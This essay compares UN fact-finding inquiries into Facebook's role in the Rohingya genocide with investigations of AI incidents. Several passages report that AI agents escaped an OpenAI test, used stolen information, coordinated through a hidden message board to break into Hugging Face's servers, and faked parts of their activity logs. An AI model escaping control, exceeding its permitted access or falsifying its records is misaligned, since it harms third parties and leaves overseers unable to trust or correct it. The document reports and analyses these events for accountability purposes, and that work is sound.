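# Independent Inquiries into Platform Harms as Models for Investigating AI Incidents

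## How a fact-finding inquiry works

A fact-finding inquiry is a time-limited investigation that establishes what happened and why, and reports publicly, without itself convicting or fining anyone. Governments, parliaments and United Nations bodies set up such inquiries after massacres, disasters and institutional failures. Since 2017, several inquiries, including the UN mission on Myanmar, have examined what part social media platforms played in mass violence. In the summer of 2026, outside researchers began similar investigations of serious AI failures after AI agents (programs that pursue a goal through many steps without supervision) escaped from a test at the developer OpenAI and broke into the servers of another company, Hugging Face. Both kinds of investigation are difficult because a private company holds much of the evidence.

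The UN has been conducting fact-finding inquiries the longest. *Commissions of Inquiry and Fact-Finding Missions* (2015), a guide from the UN human rights office (OHCHR), describes them as temporary, non-judicial bodies that investigate alleged violations of international law and recommend how to respond. By 2015 the office had supported close to 50 such bodies.

A fact-finding inquiry starts from an event and asks an open question about it. Other procedures also bring out facts about a company's conduct, but as a by-product. In an enforcement case, a regulator gathers evidence on whether the company broke a rule, so the case leaves out harms that broke no rule. In a lawsuit, the two sides choose the questions, and although a court can force them to exchange documents, they may settle before anyone rules on the facts. Prosecutors look for individual guilt, so they leave aside many facts that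 don't bear on a crime. An auditor compares a company's practice with a standard, usually on a schedule, whether or not anything has gone wrong. An inquiry's findings are not binding, though OHCHR notes that international tribunals have drawn on them.

### The working parts

Inquiries differ in who sets them up, who pays for them and who controls publication. They also differ in their terms of reference, access to evidence, power to compel it, methods, standard of proof and follow-up.

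Whoever sets up an inquiry usually makes the final decisions on its members, deadline and budget. A short deadline alone can severely limit the investigation. The Human Rights Council, the UN's main political body for human rights, created a commission on Côte d'Ivoire in March 2011 and wanted the report in June, which left the commissioners about six weeks to investigate and write. Some fields have a permanent investigator, so no one has to convene an inquiry after each incident. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigates every civil aviation accident in the country, determines the probable cause and issues safety recommendations, according to the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*.

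Terms of reference set out in writing the questions, period, places and subjects an inquiry will cover. UN commissioners draft theirs from the mandate their parent body gives them, which leaves them limited room for interpretation. In 2006 the Human Rights Council asked a commission to look only at Israel's actions in Lebanon. The commissioners thought the conduct of Hezbollah, Israel's opponent, mattered too, but concluded that investigating its actions in Israel would usurp the Council's powers. Three years later the Council passed a similarly one-sided resolution on Gaza, but its president used the letters appointing the members to widen the mandate to every violation connected with the military operations.

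Governments under investigation often deny investigators access to people, places and records. Investigators on Syria and Gaza responded by meeting witnesses in neighbouring countries, inviting others to testify abroad, and relying on official statements and public material. These methods work tolerably well when the evidence is in people's memories. They work badly for records that only a platform company holds, such as deleted posts, links between accounts, reach figures and internal messages, because witnesses can seldom take these across a border.

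The power to compel is the legal authority to make a person or company hand over records or testify, with a penalty for refusal. UN missions generally lack it. When the Human Rights Council set up its commission on North Korea in 2013, for example, the Council could only urge the government to cooperate. Courts, many parliaments and some public inquiries have the power, though mostly within their own countries.

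UN investigators interview witnesses in private, visit sites, copy documents, and study video and satellite images. OHCHR advises them to look for two other independent and reliable sources for each piece of information, or one if the original source is first-hand and reliable. If the victim of torture or sexual violence is the only witness, investigators may check whether the account fits a pattern of similar incidents.

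The standard of proof is how sure an inquiry must be before it states something as a finding. Criminal courts convict only on proof beyond reasonable doubt. The balance of probabilities, common in civil courts, means more likely than not, and the commission on Libya used it in 2011. UN inquiries most often use a lower standard, reasonable grounds to believe. The commission on Syria took this to mean a reliable body of evidence, consistent with other information, indicating that an incident occurred. Investigators do not use the labels uniformly. OHCHR classifies a 2010 mission on Israel's attack on an aid flotilla as using the balance of probabilities, although its members wrote that they had to feel "sure" of their conclusions.

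These standards developed around the question of whether an event took place. It is harder to establish how much a platform contributed to a harm, by making it more likely or worse, because that requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. Investigators can have reasonable grounds to believe that a post called for murder, that many people saw it and that a murder followed, yet have very little evidence about whether the victim would have lived without the platform.

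OHCHR recommends that inquiry reports generally be public, but up to 2015 only two UN inquiries, on Timor-Leste and Guinea, had publicly named individual perpetrators. The others gave the names to senior UN officials in confidence. The commission on Darfur said it did this to respect the suspects' rights, to protect witnesses, and because it had no investigative or prosecutorial powers. A company that supplies confidential material may also want a say in the text. It then matters whether the investigators can publish a redaction statement explaining what they removed and whether this affected the findings.

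Follow-up is the weakest part of a temporary inquiry. A UN commission's work ends when it submits its report, and the governments and agencies it addressed decide what to do. A permanent body can at least track responses to its recommendations. The NTSB, for example, lists the recommendations to the US Department of Transportation and the Coast Guard that it closed in 2025 because it found their response unacceptable.

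Changing one part of an inquiry's design can change its findings. Suppose a riot kills 30 people on 20 June. The company whose platform the rioters used hires respected outsiders to investigate, opens its records to them and promises to publish their report in full, but limits the inquiry to the period from 10 to 25 June. They find that moderators deleted most calls for violence within a day, and they truthfully report that the company reacted fast. Had the period begun on 1 May, they would also have found a change to the ranking software that tripled the organisers' audience, and an engineer's unanswered warning about it.

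The dates an inquiry covers have already mattered in an AI case. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that OpenAI limited the outside investigators of the Hugging Face hack to events in an 18-day period, from 26 June to 13 July, although the company acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity in May. An inquiry with those dates could not determine whether the May activity was important. The investigators, from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, also agreed not to examine how effective OpenAI's safeguards had been.

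### How platforms contribute to violence

An inquiry into a platform looks for ways the platform contributed to violence, and seldom for a sole cause, because people write the posts that urge violence and people carry it out. The simplest contribution is hosting, which gives someone who wants a neighbouring community driven out an audience and a place to organise, almost free of charge. Recommending goes further, since software that ranks posts by the reactions they are likely to get may show an inflammatory rumour to people who never looked for it. A company can also fail to moderate, by leaving such material up after users report it or by employing too few people who read the language. Anyone who looked in time could save a public post, but the evidence of the ranking software's effects is in reach figures, and the evidence of moderation failures is in complaint queues and staffing records,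 all of which the company keeps.

### What counts as an AI incident

An inquiry needs an event to investigate, and definitions of an AI incident differ on which events count. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, has the broadest official definition, which Perset and Aranda (2024) set out in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* after consulting governments and outside experts. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the OECD definition with the narrower ones in the European Union's AI Act and SB 53, California's 2025 law on the most capable ("frontier") AI models.

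| Term | What has to happen | Near misses |
|---|---|---|
| OECD: "AI incident" | An AI system's development, use or malfunction leads, even indirectly, to harm to health; disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of human rights or of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights; or harm to property, communities or the environment | Not covered; the OECD classes them as "AI hazards" |
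| EU AI Act: "serious incident" | An AI system's malfunction, or an incident involving it, leads, even indirectly, to death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; a breach of EU duties protecting fundamental rights; or serious harm to property or the environment | Not covered |
| California: "critical safety incident" | Death or bodily injury from loss of control of a frontier model, or from tampering with or theft of its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model); harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about; or a model's deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Covered only in the case of deception |

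New York and Illinois use California's definition of catastrophic risk, which sets the threshold at more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than a billion dollars in damage.

Whether the Hugging Face hack counts as an AI incident depends on the wording of the definition. It probably counts under the OECD's, which includes financial harm to organisations under harm to property. In California, Mission Local reported, a state emergency official told legislators in August 2026 that the hack "did not meet the threshold". *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains why California's law might not cover it. Nobody was killed or injured, so the hack could qualify only under the deception category, which requires all of its elements to be present. The agents did bypass restrictions and use stolen information in OpenAI's test, but it was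 unclear in July whether they had tried to hide this. The test was for hacking skill, not deception. The hardest element to satisfy is a material increase in catastrophic risk, since most gains in a model's abilities raise that risk a little.

Their broader objection is that the law has the order backwards, because the duty to report depends on whether a model deceived anyone, and officials would often need an investigation to learn that. The emergency office replied that SB 53 was never meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That is a fair point about burden, but a weak one when a report is little more than a date and a short summary. The threshold may still change, because LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom ordered new safety rules that September.

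Aviation investigators also examine accidents in which no one dies. In January 2024 a panel filling an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737-9 in flight, and eight of the 177 people on board received minor injuries. The NTSB ran a full investigation, which took until June 2025, and determined that four critical bolts were missing when the airline received the aircraft. A broader definition of a serious AI incident than any of the statutory ones therefore seems right for deciding what deserves an inquiry. It would cover any event in which an AI system caused or nearly caused grave harm, or acted outside its developer's control. The Hugging Face hack meets this definition without any need to establish deception.

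### How the two subjects differ

Platform harm usually develops over months, and thousands of people who chose to post, share, believe or act stand between the ranking software and a killing. The investigator's main problem is to work out how much the platform added. An AI incident may result from the system's own actions within hours, with no crowd in between. An agent's transcript, the stored record of its run, may contain the command that opened the server, which makes it much easier to establish who did what. Investigators must still establish why the agent did it and whether the record is true. In the OpenAI case, about 1,200 agents found a hidden message board and some 700 joined the attack. According to METR, agents also faked parts of their own activity logs.

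Platform harms and AI incidents overlap. The OpenAI episode spread over weeks, and recommendation software is often an AI system. Perset and Aranda count hate speech among the harms to fundamental rights and accept that small incidents can add up to a serious one. A platform's part in a massacre could therefore qualify as a serious AI incident under the OECD's wording.

The two also differ in who first knows that something has happened. Survivors of mass violence know it happened and can often tell an investigator who attacked them. After the 2026 hack, according to the San Francisco broadcaster KQED, Hugging Face had found and stopped the break-in without help several days before OpenAI realised that one of its tests was the source. An investigator who arrived in between would first have had to work out whose system was responsible.

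## Witness interviews and public posts: the UN mission on Myanmar

The Rohingya are a mostly Muslim minority in Rakhine State, in the west of Myanmar, and the authorities have denied most of them citizenship. On 25 August 2017 an armed group, the Arakan Rohingya Salvation Army (ARSA), attacked a military base and up to 30 security posts there and killed 12 members of the security forces. Within hours the army began what the government called "clearance operations", which spread to hundreds of villages. Soldiers would arrive in the early hours, set houses on fire and shoot at people as they ran. They killed thousands and raped women and girls on a massive scale. By mid-August 2018 nearly 725,000 Rohingya had fled to Bangladesh, according to the UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the independent international fact-finding mission on Myanmar* (2018).

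### Investigating from outside the country

The Human Rights Council had created the mission on 24 March 2017, five months before these attacks. Its members were Marzuki Darusman of Indonesia, who chaired it, Radhika Coomaraswamy of Sri Lanka and Christopher Sidoti of Australia. The Council told them to establish the facts about alleged abuses by the military and security forces, so that the perpetrators could be held accountable. The members chose to start from 2011 because fighting resumed in the north of the country that year. This let them follow the anti-Muslim campaigns through an earlier wave of killings in Rakhine in 2012 and up to 2017. They also read the mandate as covering armed groups and other non-state actors, but they examined Facebook because of hate speech, which the Council's resolution had urged the government to tackle.

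Myanmar never let the mission into the country. The mission asked for access in three letters between September 2017 and January 2018, sent a list of questions in March 2018 and later shared its draft findings for correction, but the government never officially responded. China and India also did not reply to requests to visit. The mission's members and staff travelled instead to Bangladesh, Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and the United Kingdom.

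The UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the detailed findings of the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission* (2018) describes how the mission chose its witnesses. Staff conducted 875 in-depth interviews with victims and eyewitnesses, nearly 40 per cent of them women. In the refugee camps of southern Bangladesh, they picked some people at random during unplanned visits to different parts of a camp, and gave priority to those who had just crossed the border. They sought out others to check particular incidents. Where possible, they interviewed only people who had not yet told their story to a journalist or another organisation, which lowers the risk of rehearsed accounts. They could not interview any serving officials or soldiers, and they dropped several leads because following them might have endangered a witness.

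The mission's members argued that entering Myanmar would not necessarily have given them more reliable information, since people there risked reprisals for talking to the UN. This argument is persuasive for eyewitness accounts but less so for physical evidence, because the mission found that bulldozers were flattening the burned villages.

Satellite images made up for some of this. With help from UNOSAT, the UN's satellite analysts, the mission counted at least 392 villages partly or wholly destroyed, 40 per cent of all settlements in northern Rakhine. The images also contradicted a speech, posted on Facebook, in which Aung San Suu Kyi, the country's civilian leader, said the operations had ended on 5 September 2017. According to the UN Human Rights Council's summary report, a significant part of the burning took place after that date.

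The mission applied the reasonable-grounds standard and followed OHCHR's guidance on corroboration. It accepted photographs, videos and documents only if staff could authenticate them. It treated public admissions by officials as first-hand information, which made Facebook a source of evidence about the army as well as a subject of the inquiry.

On 1 September 2017, at the height of the operations, the commander-in-chief, Senior General Min Aung Hlaing, wrote on Facebook that the "Bengali problem" had become "an unfinished job". (Officials say "Bengali" to imply that the Rohingya are foreigners.) The mission cited the post as evidence that the army's leaders had planned the operations and as evidence of genocidal intent. The legal scholar Emma Irving, in *‘The Role of Social Media is Significant’*, pointed out that the mission had other evidence for both findings, but that this post was the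 only item it expressly set out in the summary report. Public posts are strongest as evidence in cases like this, where investigators don't need the platform's internal records to know whose page it was or what it said.

### Gathering the posts

For everything else on Facebook, staff worked with what any user could see. They monitored newspapers, broadcasts and websites, and came across more than 150 public social media accounts, pages and groups that regularly spread hate speech against Muslims or Rohingya. They paid most attention to influential Facebook accounts that posted daily or hourly. All had more than 10,000 followers, and some had over a million. They also reviewed posts from the months after August 2017 on the official pages of the commander-in-chief, the Ministry of Information and Aung San Suu Kyi's information committee. They saved screenshots, which proved useful because some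 posts later disappeared.

This method is a sensible way to find out what the loudest accounts were posting. It cannot measure how common hate speech was on Facebook, because staff sought out the worst accounts instead of taking a representative sample.

Some examples came from people with no obvious link to extremism. In October 2016 Tun Lwin, a well-known meteorologist with over 1.5 million followers, called on the people of Myanmar to unite and secure the "west gate", meaning the border with Bangladesh, against a common enemy. His post drew 47,000 reactions and nearly 10,000 shares, and several commenters demanded the "eradication" of the Rohingya. On 26 August 2017, the day after the ARSA attacks, another user announced that a just war had begun. The user applied the word "terrorists" to both ARSA and the Rohingya population, and asked the army to turn them into powder. That post had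 20,000 reactions and more than 11,000 shares by July 2018.

Other posts targeted individuals. In March 2016 a user posted an attack on Ko Ni, a Muslim lawyer who advised the National League for Democracy, the party then about to take office. Several commenters called for his removal. An assassin killed him at Yangon airport in January 2017. The mission reported both the post and the killing but did not conclude that the post had led to the killing.

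Mission staff also saw first-hand how Facebook handled complaints. A user had posted that a human rights defender was a Muslim "national traitor" for allegedly cooperating with the mission. Other users shared or re-posted this more than 1,000 times, and commenters called for the person's death. The mission reported the post four times through the ordinary reporting tool, and each time Facebook answered that it broke no specific rule. Facebook did not reply to an email sent to one of its official addresses. It removed the post several weeks later, after the mission went through a personal contact at the company, but months afterwards staff still found at least 16 copies. Meanwhile, the human rights defender received death threats. The mission had seen many similar campaigns against activists and journalists. Although this was only one case, it is better evidence of how moderation worked than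 most outsiders could get, because the investigators knew what they had reported, when, and how Facebook responded.

### From a "determining role" to a climate

The mission made its best-known statement about Facebook at a press briefing in March 2018, after an interim report to the Council. Darusman told reporters that social media had played a "determining role" in Myanmar, and that social media there meant Facebook. Reuters' *U.N. Investigators Cite Facebook Role in Myanmar Crisis* reported the remark, and TIME repeated it along with the mission's description of incitement as "rampant" and "unchecked".

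The members were more cautious in September. In the summary report they called the role of social media "significant", and in the detailed report they wrote that it was "difficult to establish" whether the hate campaigns had led or contributed to outbreaks of violence. They had received information that some places had seen violence after hate sermons and that online hate speech seemed to peak around outbreaks, which suggested that the link was "more than circumstantial". They asked for a comprehensive examination of these patterns. They had "no doubt" about a weaker claim, that the prevalence of hate speech, on Facebook and elsewhere, had significantly contributed to tension and to a climate in which people may become more receptive to calls for violence.

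Taken literally, "determining role" would mean that Facebook decided the outcome, but the mission's own findings suggest otherwise. The army moved troops into northern Rakhine from early August 2017, flew in two infantry divisions and armed local men, which the mission took as signs of a planned operation. Soldiers entered the villages under orders and did not need Facebook to prompt them. Facebook more plausibly influenced the Rakhine civilians who joined some of the attacks and the wider public that approved of them. Darusman may have meant something like this, because he went on to speak of the "acrimony and dissension and conflict" that social media had caused within the public.

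The clearest sequence from post to violence is the one that led to a riot in Mandalay in July 2014. An online report accused two Muslim teashop owners, by name, of raping a Buddhist woman. Wirathu, an ultranationalist monk, shared it on Facebook with a warning that "all Burmans must be ready". Violence broke out the next day and two people died. The supposed victim reportedly admitted later that she had invented the story. The government reportedly blocked Facebook in the city to stop the incitement, so it evidently believed the platform mattered. But this sequence doesn't show whether a printed rumour would have had the same effect. Wirathu's allies in MaBaTha, the main Buddhist nationalist organisation, also spread their message through sermons, videos, magazines and Sunday schools, so a good deal of the incitement would have remained without Facebook.

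### What public evidence could not settle

The interviews and posts establish that incitement was public and widespread, and that people had told Facebook about it. In April 2018, six Myanmar civil society groups criticised the company in an open letter to its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, for relying too much on third parties and having no proper channel for emergencies. Facebook acknowledged that it had been "too slow" to act.

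Facebook answered some of the mission's questions. In a written submission, it described its efforts to remove hate speech and its products in Myanmar, including a free basic version available there from July 2016 to September 2017. It did not supply country-specific data on how hate speech spread. The mission wrote that Facebook had been "unable" to provide this data and was in the early stages of becoming more transparent, whereas Irving called the company unwilling. An investigator without access to the company's systems has little way to tell which description is right.

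Without that data the mission could not work out how many people a post had reached. Followers could pass posts on without limit, and many messages went through private channels such as Viber and Facebook's own Messenger, which staff could not see. The public counters are of limited use. The 20,000 reactions to the "just war" post, for example, are a total from July 2018, so they don't show how many people read it in the weeks when the villages were burning.

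The mission also could not tell why a post spread. Eleven thousand shares might mean that readers passed it along eagerly, or that Facebook's ranking software kept promoting it. Its section on Facebook contains no finding on ranking. Irving argued at the time that the algorithms favoured posts that stirred anger and fear, though she relied on press reports and on research about Germany. Four years later, Amnesty International reached a stronger conclusion in *The social atrocity*, that the algorithms had "proactively amplified" incitement against the Rohingya.

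Public pages can also hide who runs them, and the mission found it hard to get a full picture of who started the hate messages. The Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar, the UN body that later took over the mission's evidence, learned more by using non-public records about the pages. Its *Anti-Rohingya Hate Speech on Facebook* (2024) identified 43 pages as a single network with clear ties to the military, partly because many of them shared administrators and internet addresses.

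It was just as hard to establish what the company knew. Four rejected reports and an open letter prove that outsiders had warned Facebook, but they don't show who inside the company read the warnings, what they proposed, or why managers accepted or refused it. The mission also didn't know who had seen the incitement or what Facebook's software and staff had done with it, so it had no basis for estimating how much of the violence was due to the platform.

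### What came of it

The mission published its main findings on 27 August 2018 and named six senior military figures, including the commander-in-chief, which UN inquiries had rarely done before. The same day, Facebook announced that it had removed 18 Facebook accounts, 52 Facebook pages and one Instagram account, which together had almost 12 million followers. It banned 20 individuals and organisations, including Min Aung Hlaing. It also reported removing 46 pages and 12 accounts for "coordinated inauthentic behaviour", after finding that seemingly independent news and opinion pages were covertly pushing the army's messages. The mission had no power over Facebook, but its publicity secured within a day the action that Myanmar activists had failed to get by complaining. The UN Fact-Finding Mission on Myanmar (2018) did not release its full 440-page account until 18 September.

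Facebook also kept the content and data of the pages it removed, though as recently as June it had told the mission that its policies did not allow this. The reversal was welcome to anyone hoping for prosecutions, but it shows how much the evidence depended on the company's choice, since no one had ordered it to preserve anything.

In November, Facebook (2018) also reported that it had acted on about 64,000 pieces of content in Myanmar under its hate speech rules in the third quarter of the year. That number measures the company's own activity, and a reader can't tell whether it is large without knowing how much hate speech remained or how many people saw it.

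The mission's most far-reaching proposal was that Facebook and other platforms allow an "independent and thorough examination" of how people had used them to incite violence in Myanmar, including the extent to which posts had led to real-world violence. Sri Lanka Brief's *OHCHR Myanmar report* reprints this and the other recommendations to the companies. The mission also wanted platforms to keep removed material indefinitely for courts and other credible accountability bodies, and to publish regular figures on violations, complaints and removals. The companies were free to ignore these recommendations. Facebook had already told the mission in June that it would arrange its own human-rights impact assessment. The Council extended the mission for a year, but the UN Human Rights Council's 2019 report describes the mission's remaining task as preparing the evidence for transfer to the new investigative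 mechanism.

The shortage of data continues. Human Rights Myanmar's *a year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar* tracked hateful posts for a month, reported those still online and appealed refusals where possible. This was a larger and more systematic version of what the mission had done with a single post. Over a third of the original posts were still public after a month. The researchers warn that their sample does not represent all hate speech in the country, because, as Human Rights Myanmar noted in 2026, platforms still disclose no country-specific data on harmful content.

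### The commission on Ethiopia

In December 2021 the Council set up another commission, on the war that had begun in Ethiopia's Tigray region a year earlier. Coomaraswamy served on this one too, and it worked under similar conditions and applied the same standard of proof. The Ethiopian government did not answer requests for access, and Djibouti and Sudan did not respond to requests to meet refugees. The commissioners relied on 545 interviews, held remotely or in neighbouring countries, and on satellite images and documents. In the UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the International Commission of Human Rights Experts on Ethiopia* (2023), they wrote that they were struck by the amount of hateful discourse in the country, "particularly online", and that narratives calling for the elimination of the Tigray People's Liberation Front, the party the government was fighting, were prevalent on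 social media.

On incitement, however, the Ethiopia commission found that the Ethiopian authorities had broken international law by engaging in prohibited speech and failing to prevent it, offline and online. It made no similar finding about a platform company. The Myanmar mission had treated hate speech as one of its main subjects, in a country where Facebook was effectively the internet for many people. The Ethiopia commission had less capacity for such work. Much of its staff did not start until March 2023, and material it had requested from a joint UN and Ethiopian investigation arrived more than a year late, after its own investigating had ended. UN News (2023) reported that when the mandate ended that October, the commissioners had lacked the time and resources to determine even whether extermination or genocide had taken place.

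That same month, *Ethiopia*, from the campaigning organisation Amnesty International, announced a 64-page study of Facebook. According to the announcement, the platform's algorithms had "supercharged" the spread of harmful rhetoric against Tigrayans, and failures by its owner, Meta, had contributed to the killing of a Tigrayan chemistry professor, Meareg Amare. Meta disputed the findings.

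## Records held by the platform: the fight over Facebook's Myanmar data

Most of what the 2018 mission could not learn about Facebook was in the company's own records. The Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar (IIMM, or the Mechanism), a UN body, sought those records. The Human Rights Council created it in 2018 to collect and analyse evidence of the most serious international crimes committed in the country since 2011, and to prepare files for any national, regional or international court with jurisdiction over them.

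The Mechanism therefore works more like a prosecutor's investigators than like a fact-finding inquiry. It keeps most of its evidence confidential and publishes only selected analyses. According to IIMM's *ICJ*, its web page about the genocide case against Myanmar, the Mechanism shares information only if the provider consents and its staff judge that nobody will be at risk. It cannot put anyone on trial or compel a company to hand over records.

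### What the Mechanism received, and when

When Facebook removed the military's pages and accounts in August 2018, it kept copies, as the US federal judge James Boasberg (2021) described in *Application Pursuant to 28 U.S.C. 1782 et al v. Facebook, Inc*. The removed posts and messages stayed on the same servers, in the same format as before. Facebook routinely stores removed material this way in case a user successfully appeals, and it also wanted to be able to answer a lawful request from a body such as the UN. It kept some of the content because the Mechanism asked it to.

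The Mechanism still had to obtain the copies. In August 2020, after about a year of talks, its head, Nicholas Koumjian, told Reuters that Facebook held material highly relevant to serious international crimes and had shared none of it. Later that month the company supplied a first data set, which the Mechanism said met only part of its requests. The timing suggests that public criticism helped, as it had in 2018. Facebook had another reason to look cooperative, because Gambia had asked a US court in June to force it to release similar records.

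The deliveries continued, and by December 2021, according to Boasberg, Facebook had made 13 of them, totaling about 1.5 million pages, and was still discussing further requests. In September 2022 Koumjian told the Human Rights Council that the company had shared millions of items from networks it had taken down for misrepresenting who they were. Outsiders can't tell from these totals how much of the material the Mechanism wanted was delivered, and the Mechanism itself could only partly know what Facebook had held back.

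### Gambia asks a US court

Gambia sued Myanmar for genocide in November 2019 at the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN court that settles disputes between states. The ICJ has no authority over private companies, so in June 2020 Gambia applied to the federal district court in Washington, D.C., under section 1782, a US statute that allows a district court to order a person or company to produce documents or testimony for use in a foreign or international tribunal.

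Gambia asked for 12 categories of documents and communications connected with pages and accounts linked to Myanmar officials, including both public posts and private messages. It also asked for the documents from Facebook's investigation of the army's covert pages and for a company representative to testify about them. Gambia was looking for evidence of genocidal intent, the hardest element of genocide to prove, and officials might well have been franker in private messages than on their public pages.

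Facebook (2020) replied that it was willing to help hold people accountable but that US law limited what it could hand over. The Stored Communications Act bars companies that carry people's messages from disclosing their contents, and Facebook argued that Gambia was asking it to break a criminal statute that protected billions of users. It also called the request unduly burdensome.

The first judge to rule mostly sided with Gambia. In *Republic of the Gambia v. Facebook, Inc* (2021), Magistrate Judge Zia Faruqui of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ordered the company in September 2021 to release much of the deleted content, including private material, along with any documents from its internal investigation that were not legally privileged. He refused the request for testimony as too burdensome. According to a note by the American Society of International Law (ASIL), Faruqui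 wrote that withholding the content would mean "throwing away the opportunity to understand how disinformation begat genocide", and that the Act badly needed updating.

Facebook objected, and the case went to Judge Boasberg. By then the company had agreed to produce public posts and their metadata, so he ruled only on the part of the order covering private pages and messages, which he cancelled in December 2021.

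The ruling depended on whether Facebook's copies of the removed material were backups. The 1986 Act bars a message service from knowingly disclosing communications that it holds in "electronic storage", which includes copies it stores "for purposes of backup protection". Both sides accepted that Facebook was such a service. Gambia, like Faruqui, reasoned that the copies were not backups, because a backup needs an original and Facebook had deleted the originals. Boasberg answered that people keep backups because the original may disappear. He added that the idea of an original makes little sense for electronic messages, because even the recipient gets only a copy.

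He also worried that, under Gambia's reading, a platform could escape the Act by closing someone's account and could then give that person's private messages to a government or anyone else. This is a serious objection because closing accounts is entirely within a company's control. It applies most strongly to people quite unlike Myanmar's generals, such as a dissident whose account a platform shuts down under government pressure.

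The breadth of the request was a separate problem. Many people in Myanmar used Facebook for most of their personal communications, so an officer's private messages would include exchanges with relatives and friends who had done nothing wrong. When Gambia renewed its request, Facebook argued that nothing in the record justified a subpoena for "hundreds of removed private accounts", Law360 reported in January 2022. Gambia could have met this complaint by asking only for the messages of named commanders in the weeks around August 2017, but that request would still have failed under Boasberg's reading of the Act, which protects private messages regardless of how many are requested. Law360 later reported that Gambia's argument that US law did not cover the people who had posted the content had been found "unpersuasive".

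Facebook read the Act as barring it from disclosing private messages, so the 1.5 million pages the Mechanism had received presumably contained few or none. The Mechanism's most important findings did not depend on private messages.

### The 43 pages

In March 2024 the Mechanism published its analysis of hate speech on 43 Facebook pages. Meta had removed the pages in August 2018, six for involvement in human rights violations and 37 for concealing who was behind them. The Mechanism examined their posts from July to December 2017, a period that covers the army's operations in Rakhine and the 55 days before the ARSA attacks.

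The analysts searched the posts for material that met their definition of hate speech and found more than 10,000 examples, according to Rohingya Vision's *IIMM announces Myanmar military's spread of anti-Rohingya hate speech*. The posts presented the Rohingya as a threat to Buddhism and to Myanmar's other ethnic groups. One post had more than 200 comments inciting violence, with calls to shoot the Rohingya, kill them or drive them out of the country.

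The analysts then worked out who was behind the pages. Many of the pages shared creators, editors, administrators and internet addresses, and the Myanmar military used the same addresses, Dawn reported. Identical material often appeared on several pages, sometimes within minutes. Together these signs are strong evidence of a single operation, though any one of them could have an innocent explanation, since an office may share a connection and unrelated pages often copy each other.

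The 2018 mission could not have shown this by reading more pages, because a Facebook user can see a page's name, posts and follower count but not the address from which someone published a post. The army also hid its involvement well. Boasberg listed some of the most popular covert pages that Facebook removed in 2018, including "Beauty and Classic" and "Let's Laugh Casually". Outsiders had only Facebook's word that such pages belonged to the army, but the Mechanism checked the connection itself.

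The records also allowed the Mechanism to compare the timing of the campaign with events on the ground. According to Dawn, it found that the campaign was under way while many villages burned, and continued as hundreds of thousands of people fled. The mission had described a general climate of hatred over several years, but could attribute only part of it to specific sources. After the 2024 analysis, investigators could say that the army was spreading hatred of a population while its soldiers were attacking that population.

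The analysis is limited, partly because Meta had effectively chosen the sample. The company had detected and removed all 43 pages in a single month. In October and December 2018 it removed another 425 pages, 135 accounts and 17 groups, and it may never have found others. The 10,000 posts are therefore a minimum for the military's output over those six months. They also don't show how much hate speech came from civilians, whose accounts were among those the mission had monitored.

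The Mechanism also did not establish how many people the posts influenced. It said the network had the "potential to reach an audience of millions", as quoted in The Jakarta Post's *Myanmar army behind Facebook pages spewing hate speech* (2024). That phrase refers to followers, and the posts' actual reach remained as uncertain as it had been for the mission.

### The evidence at the International Court of Justice

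The ICJ heard the genocide case from 12 to 29 January 2026. The Mechanism had given both sides nine analytical reports, including the Facebook study, along with 40 witness statements and other documents. It described these as a small but representative part of its evidence. In 2020 the Human Rights Council had specifically asked it to cooperate with the ICJ.

Gambia's lawyers spent much of 13 January discussing propaganda. According to Maryknoll Magazine's *International Court* (2026), they described a systematic campaign in which hundreds of military operatives ran fake Facebook accounts. They also had a sworn statement from a senior Meta executive. Matthew Smith, head of the human rights group Fortify Rights and a member of Gambia's delegation, told TRT World in *'Most comprehensive genocide case ever'* (2026) that the executive had confirmed that Facebook removed pages, including the commander-in-chief's,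 for promoting hatred of the Rohingya.

Myanmar's lawyers attacked the UN material in general. *From Fact-Finding to Fact-Proving at the ICJ* (Opinio Juris, 2026) summarises their argument that a document deserves no special weight merely because a UN body wrote it, and that judges should look at its sources, methods, quality and access to evidence. This is a reasonable test, and the Facebook study does better on it than most human rights reports because it draws on records that the platform's systems created automatically at the time. Its weakness is that few people can repeat it, because the Mechanism shares only selected material from its collection. Readers have to rely on the Mechanism's account of the underlying logs. Myanmar's army was still unusually well placed to dispute the findings, since it would know which internet addresses were its own.

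On 19 November 2026 the International Court of Justice ruled by nine votes to six in *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026) that Myanmar had committed genocide against the Rohingya in 2017. The Court had never before found a state responsible for committing genocide. The judgment has a separate section on the "Facebook military network". According to *The ICJ Has Ruled on Myanmar's Genocide. What About Facebook?* (Solomon, 2026), the judges treated the military's hate campaign, including its coordinated use of Facebook, as circumstantial evidence of genocidal intent. They found that the campaign and a history of discriminatory laws had "created an atmosphere that was conducive to the violence".

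Facebook posts were therefore part of the evidence, though probably a fairly small part. The judges also considered earlier military operations, the selective burning of Rohingya villages, sexual violence, attacks on children and the scale of the operations. The majority might well have reached the same result without the 43 pages. The Mechanism says the judges gave considerable weight to its witness statements and six of its analytical reports because its methods were rigorous.

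The evidence also had to meet a much stricter standard than the mission's reasonable grounds. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026), the legal scholar Marko Milanovic explained that the Court requires fully convincing evidence and can infer genocidal intent from circumstances only if no other inference is reasonable. In earlier genocide cases over the former Yugoslavia, the judges could build on a criminal tribunal's judgments, but here they relied mainly on UN investigators. Six judges dissented. Milanovic's first reading of their opinion was that they thought the evidence, even if entirely true, did not make genocide the only reasonable explanation. On that reading, better proof of who ran the pages would not have answered their objection. Myanmar's government called the ruling unfair, according to AFP's *Myanmar says international court's genocide ruling unfair* (2026).

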